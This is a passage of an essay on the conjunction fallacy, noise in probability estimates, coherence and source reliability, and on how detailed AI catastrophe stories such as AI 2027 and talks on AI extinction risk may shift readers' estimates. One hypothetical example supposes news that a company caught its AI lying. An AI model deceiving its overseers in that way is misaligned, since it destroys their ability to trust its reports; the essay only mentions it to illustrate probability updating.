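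Unpacking can also push estimates too high. Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with exactly that many children. The average estimates for the ten digits added up to more than 100%, so at least some were too high. The digit came from each person's own telephone number, so nobody could have taken it as a hint from the experimenters.

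Support theory therefore predicts that people's estimates for the parts will add up to more than their estimate for the whole, but it doesn't predict which will be closer to the truth. The theory also implies that estimates for a claim and its denial add up to 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found totals both above and below that.

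The table's last row suggests a precaution for a reader who has spent an hour on one route to catastrophe, and so has unpacked only part of one side of the question. Before changing his estimate, he could spend another hour on ways AI might not cause a catastrophe, and some time on routes to catastrophe that the story leaves out.

### Noise in the estimates

There is another explanation for parts that add up to more than the whole, and it favours the opposite correction. Costello and Watts (2016), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, proposed that people estimate a probability by recalling a sample of cases and counting those that fit. This would be a sound method if memory were perfect, but people sometimes count a case wrongly. If they do so with probability d, their average estimate of an event with true probability P is:

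Average estimate = (1 − 2d) × P + d

Suppose d is 10%. People's estimates will then average 11.6% for an event with a 2% chance and 14.8% for one with a 6% chance. If three mutually exclusive stories each have a 2% chance, the estimates for them add up to about 35%, while the estimate for the general claim that covers all three is 14.8%. All four estimates are too high, proportionally more so for the stories, even though nobody has forgotten any of the routes. Someone who knew only support theory might mistakenly conclude that people had forgotten some and should raise the general estimate.

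The error in this model comes from low probability, not from detail. If a one-line claim and a long story each had a 0.3% chance, people would estimate both at 10.2% on average. Asking more people and averaging their answers wouldn't fix this, because the average is too high.

Noise also explains some of the variation in how often people commit the conjunction fallacy. People's probability estimates scatter around their averages, so they sometimes rate a conjunction as more likely than one of its parts. This happens most often when the average estimates for the conjunction and that part are close, which is the case when an unlikely event is paired with a likely one. Costello and Watts cite a 1996 study in which the error rate reached 85% for such pairs but was as low as 10% when both parts were unlikely.

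But in the original model the averages are in the right order, so random scatter can't reverse the order more than half the time. Costello and Watts had to extend the model to account for reversal rates like 85%. The original model also can't explain the Istanbul result, because the forecasters who saw the more detailed event gave a higher estimate on average.

### What else people may be judging

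Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, representativeness, does not easily explain the results of two experiments that Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen published in 1991. In one, the questions were about the hair colour and number of eyes of aliens on imaginary planets, for whom nobody has a stereotype. In the other, the conjunctions joined statements about two different people, such as "Linda is active in the feminist movement and Bill plays jazz for a ...", so no single person could resemble the description. Costello and Watts report that, when the parts were equally probable, people made the error as often in both experiments as with ordinary questions about Linda or Bill.

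A fitting description seems to matter, since students in one of Marshall and Meins's studies made more errors after reading about the characters than before. But a description also changes how probable each part seems, which could produce the same increase. If so, being wary of AI stories that resemble a familiar film isn't enough, because a story with no stereotypes could mislead a reader just as much by attaching a likely detail to an unlikely claim.

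Tentori, Crupi and Russo explain the violin experiment by proposing that people report how strongly the evidence supports a claim instead of how probable the claim is. Suppose Linda's description lowers the probability that she is a bank teller from 2% to 1% and raises the probability that she is a feminist bank teller from 0.2% to 0.8%. The description counts against the first statement and in favour of the second, but the first is still more probable.

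The same thing could happen with AI. News that a company has caught its AI lying might raise a reader's probability for a story like AI 2027 from 0.1% to 0.4%, and for AI catastrophe in general from 10% to 12%. He would be right to say that events supported the story. The news supports the story much more than the general claim if we measure support by the ratio of the new probability to the old (4 against 1.2), but it supports the general claim more if we measure by the difference (2 percentage points against 0.3). Philosophers use both measures, so this account predicts an error here only if people judge support by something like the ratio.

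The evidence for the account is mixed. Fisk, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *An evaluation of the role of inductive confirmation*, asked 80 students and staff at an English university to judge five characters, including Linda and the violinist. People who thought the evidence strongly supported an added detail also thought the detail more probable. But they were not significantly more likely to commit the conjunction fallacy, and they didn't give the conjunction a significantly higher probability.

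Shogenji and Jönsson (2019), in *A unified account of the conjunction fallacy by coherence*, criticized Tentori's account as complex and untestable in its existing form. They proposed that people respond to coherence, or how well the parts of a description fit together. The idea is still under discussion in *Coherence and the Conjunction Fallacy* (2025). One measure of coherence divides the probability that all the parts are true by the probability they would have if they were independent:

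Coherence = P(A and B and C) / (P(A) × P(B) × P(C))

By this measure, a story can be extremely coherent and still very improbable. For example, eight steps might each have a 5% chance overall, with the first making the rest likely enough that all eight happen in about 1 future in 95. The steps would then occur together about 270 million times as often as they would if they were independent, yet the story would have only about a 1% probability. The coherence of AI 2027 is therefore a good reason to reject Marcus's assumption of independence, but not a reason to think that the first step will happen.

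Trpin and Hartmann (2024), in *Explaining the Conjunction Fallacy*, think both accounts overlook that people look for explanations. For an egg that has hatched, they expect most people to rate "it was fertilized and a hen was brooding on it" as more probable than "a hen was brooding on it", and they calculate that neither account predicts this. They hadn't tested the example, and it may not be a good one, because an egg that hatched must have been fertilized. The two statements are therefore about equally probable, and someone who prefers the fuller one has hardly made a mistake.

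In *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy*, Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2018) defended the answer most people give to the Linda problem. They argued that people treat each statement as news from which they might learn something. On this account, hearing only that Linda is a bank teller would force people to rethink what kind of person she is, while hearing that she is a feminist bank teller would surprise them less, so they rate the second statement as more likely.

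To test this, they gave 85 computer science students a version of the usual description, and 64% chose the conjunction. They told another 106 students that a filter had picked out, by chance, a single database record with the same details. Only 39% of them chose the conjunction, presumably because they no longer thought of Linda as a person they could learn more about. However, when Hertwig and Gigerenzer told students that Linda was picked by chance, most still made the error.

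Maguire and colleagues acknowledged that a bet on a conjunction can never pay out as often as a bet on one of its parts, but replied that people don't bet when others may know more than they do. That seems wrong, since people bet on horses and buy shares in those conditions. Their reply also wouldn't help a reader deciding whether to support a law on AI, because he needs to know how often each outcome would happen, not how surprised he would be. A bare report that AI had caused a catastrophe would leave him wondering how. The full story would tell him, and he might find it easier to believe for that reason alone.

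All these accounts except noise suggest that a reader's high estimate for a story may reflect something real about it, such as its coherence or its support from recent news. To get a probability for the story, the reader still has to combine that information with how probable its main claims were to begin with.

### A story as evidence for the bare claim

A detailed story can also give a reader good reason to raise his estimate of the bare claim. Suppose he gives "AI causes a catastrophe by 2040" a 5% chance and has never seen anyone work out how it could happen. A capable team then publishes a mechanism, and neither he nor other critics can find a serious gap in it.

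How far he should move depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the team had a 60% chance of producing such a mechanism if a catastrophe is coming and a 30% chance if it isn't. The ratio is 2. In 1,000 equally likely cases, we would expect the following numbers:

| | Team finds a mechanism | Team fails | Total |
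|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2040 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| No catastrophe by 2040 | 285 | 665 | 950 |

The team finds a mechanism in 315 cases, and a catastrophe follows in 30 of them. The reader should therefore raise his estimate of catastrophe from 5% to 9.5%. His probability for the story can rise too, but it can't exceed 9.5%, and it should be much lower if most catastrophes would happen in some other way.

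If the team had tried and failed, the reader's estimate should have fallen to 20 in 685, or 2.9% (second column). Someone who would raise his estimate after a convincing story but wouldn't lower it after a failed attempt is not treating stories as evidence.

If the team could have written an equally convincing story whether or not the danger was real, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate should stay at 5%. The ratio also shrinks when many teams try. Suppose five teams work independently, each with the same chances as before. At least one succeeds in 99% of the cases with a catastrophe and 83% of the cases without one. Learning only that somebody has produced a good story should raise the reader's estimate from 5% to 5.9%. With 20 teams, the estimate should hardly change. Readers usually hear about successful stories but not abandoned attempts, so they may easily overestimate the ratio.

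For AI 2027, people who disagree about the danger will probably also disagree about the ratio. Marcus thinks the story has no credible mechanism for its most important steps, and if he is right, the evidence in this example doesn't exist. Lifland's account of the hopeful ending points the other way. The team tried to write a particular kind of story and couldn't make it realistic, which suggests they couldn't write a convincing story for just any outcome. But they judged realism by their own views about AI, and a team of sceptics might have found the hopeful ending easy to write and the race ending impossible.

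A reader could roughly estimate the ratio by trying to write an equally detailed story for an outcome he considers very unlikely. If that story is just as convincing, he has reason to be less impressed by the first one.

### What details reveal about the author

Details can also affect how much a reader trusts the person telling the story, a point the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann made in 2003. As Trpin and Hartmann summarize it, there is no fallacy once we account for the reliability of the sources.

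Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a leading company's AI model will be stolen this year, and an 8% chance that it will be stolen with an insider's help. He consults an adviser he knows nothing about. Half of all advisers know what will happen, and the other half toss a coin to answer each question.

- The adviser says only that there will be a theft. In 1,000 such consultations, 50 knowledgeable advisers and 250 guessers would say this. All 50 of the first group would be right, along with 25 of the guessers, so the chance of a theft is 75 in 300, or 25%.
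- The adviser says that there will be a theft and that an insider will help. Now 40 knowledgeable advisers and 125 guessers would say this, and 10 of the guessers would be right. The chance of a theft with inside help is 50 in 165, or 30%.

The reader can therefore reasonably be more confident in the detailed claim after the detailed report than in the bare claim after the bare report. This doesn't break the conjunction rule, because the two estimates rest on different evidence. After the detailed report, the chance of any theft is 32%, still higher than the 30% chance that the detailed claim is true.

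The detail raises his trust because half of the guessers who predicted a theft would have got the second answer wrong. This assumes that guessers choose the second answer by tossing a coin, but a good storyteller chooses details that make the story sound right. If every guesser who predicted a theft also added the insider for that reason, the chance of a theft with inside help would be only 60 in 290, or 21%, and the detailed report would be less convincing than the bare one.

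This argument fits AI 2027 better than it fits Linda. The AI Futures Project offered its story as its best guess, whereas nobody told the students that Linda was a feminist bank teller; the statement was only an option on a questionnaire. But the story's details can show that its authors are reliable only if unreliable authors would have been likely to choose different ones. Unreliable authors can also write a consistent story, but they are likely to get more predictions wrong, so the grading of the story's forecasts for 2025 is a better guide to its authors' reliability than its internal consistency.

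### Imagining and explaining an outcome

Some of the best evidence that stories can mislead comes from an experiment that didn't involve conjunctions. For *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked students before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who had imagined a candidate's victory thought it more likely. Carroll attributed this to availability, the tendency to judge an event as more likely when it is easier to bring to mind.

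Carter did win, so the students who imagined his victory shifted their predictions in the right direction. But they had no good reason to shift them, because the exercise gave them no information about the election.

Later experiments found the same result when they asked people to explain how an outcome might come about. Hirt and a co-author, reviewing this research, report that people who had imagined or explained an outcome gave it higher estimates than people who hadn't. Tešić and Hahn cite work going back to Koehler's in 1991 as showing that an explanation for an event makes people more confident in it. This is probably because people who explain an outcome must temporarily assume it is true. They consider how well it accounts for what they know and pay less attention to the alternatives.

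Imagination can also affect how people treat a very small probability. In *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, mock jurors read about a murder in which the defendant's DNA matched a sample from the crime. They took his claim of coincidence more seriously when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match.

These findings support the warning about detailed stories without relying on the Linda problem, since nobody had to compare "A and B" with "A" or work out what "and" meant. They also suggest that checking that a story is rated no more likely than the bare claim isn't enough. Carroll's students raised their estimates of a simple claim, either that Carter would win or that Ford would. Someone who reads AI 2027 may likewise raise their estimate for AI catastrophe in general as well as for the race ending. The two estimates would be in the right order, but both could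 be too high.

Unlike Carroll's exercise, a published story may tell the reader something he didn't know. If he learns of a real weakness in how companies control their AI, he should become more worried. The experiments on imagination can't show how much of his new worry comes from the information and how much from having pictured the result.

Political experts are also prone to this error. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had specialists work through scenarios for the futures of countries such as Canada. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the probabilities they afterward gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%. The effect was strongest among "foxes", experts who draw on many different ideas, and weaker among "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea.

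Foxes generally forecast better than hedgehogs and were better at changing their minds. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that when events surprised them, foxes revised their beliefs about 59% as much as they should have, and hedgehogs only 19%. The openness that helped foxes learn from events also seems to have made them give imagined futures too much weight.

In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2001) had already found a similar trade-off in how experts think about the past. Experts who were strongly committed to a theory and liked questions to be settled tended to reject the idea that history could easily have gone another way. Imagining particular alternatives could reduce that certainty, but experts who put more effort into it were also more likely to assign too much probability to too many alternatives.

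A detailed AI story may therefore help a reader who has never taken catastrophe seriously and mislead one who already finds most scenarios believable. Either reader can check whether their probabilities for a set of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to 100%. The organizers of a later forecasting tournament taught participants to do this as well as to use scenarios. A total above 100% shows that at least one estimate is too high, but not which one.

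### Experiments on AI risk

A few experiments have measured how people's views of AI risk change after they read or hear about it. The largest shift in estimated probability came from a public event at Harvard in March 2026, surveyed in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk on why advanced AI could cause extinction. Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions.

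The two men matched the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People chose from seven ranges, and this was a move of only one range. The average rose by 6 percentage points. Most people, 54 of the 89, didn't change their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

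| How much people had heard before | Number of people | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their views most, which we would expect if a vivid case has more effect on people with no settled estimate, but also if newcomers had more to learn. Kestin and Soares took the audience's increased confidence as further evidence that people had updated their beliefs, but this is weak evidence because people who have been misled can also become more confident. There was also no comparison group, the audience had chosen to attend, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

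Short written arguments had much less effect. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll of about 570 Americans. They estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or disempowerment, read one argument, and then estimated it again. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and the rest didn't change it. The average rose by about 1.3%. In an earlier round that listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimate and 7 raised it.

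One of the eleven arguments was a control, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, but it was among the worst at raising their estimates. How compelling people find an argument is evidently a poor guide to how much it changes their estimate, and the same may be true of readers who call an AI story compelling.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports the experiment closest to the warning about vivid detail. In the experiment, 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about a risk such as deepfakes or AI-designed chemical weapons. Some versions followed one victim, and others gave statistics about how many people were affected. Both kinds raised concern, but the stories about one victim raised it slightly more, apparently because readers found them more vivid.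 However, the researchers measured how concerned readers were, not how likely they thought the risk was, and a person can become more concerned about a danger because he better understands what it would be like, without thinking it any more likely.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports a much larger set of experiments, which showed news headlines to 10,800 people. Some headlines presented AI as a catastrophic risk, and others were about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines did not draw attention away from present harms. A headline has almost no room for the steps, actors and dates that make up a detailed story.

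None of these experiments isolates the effect of detail. The Harvard audience heard arguments, objections and answers together, the poll compared arguments with different content, and the stories about victims replaced one kind of information with another. A closer test would compare readers of the race ending with readers of a short summary that gave the same arguments and evidence.
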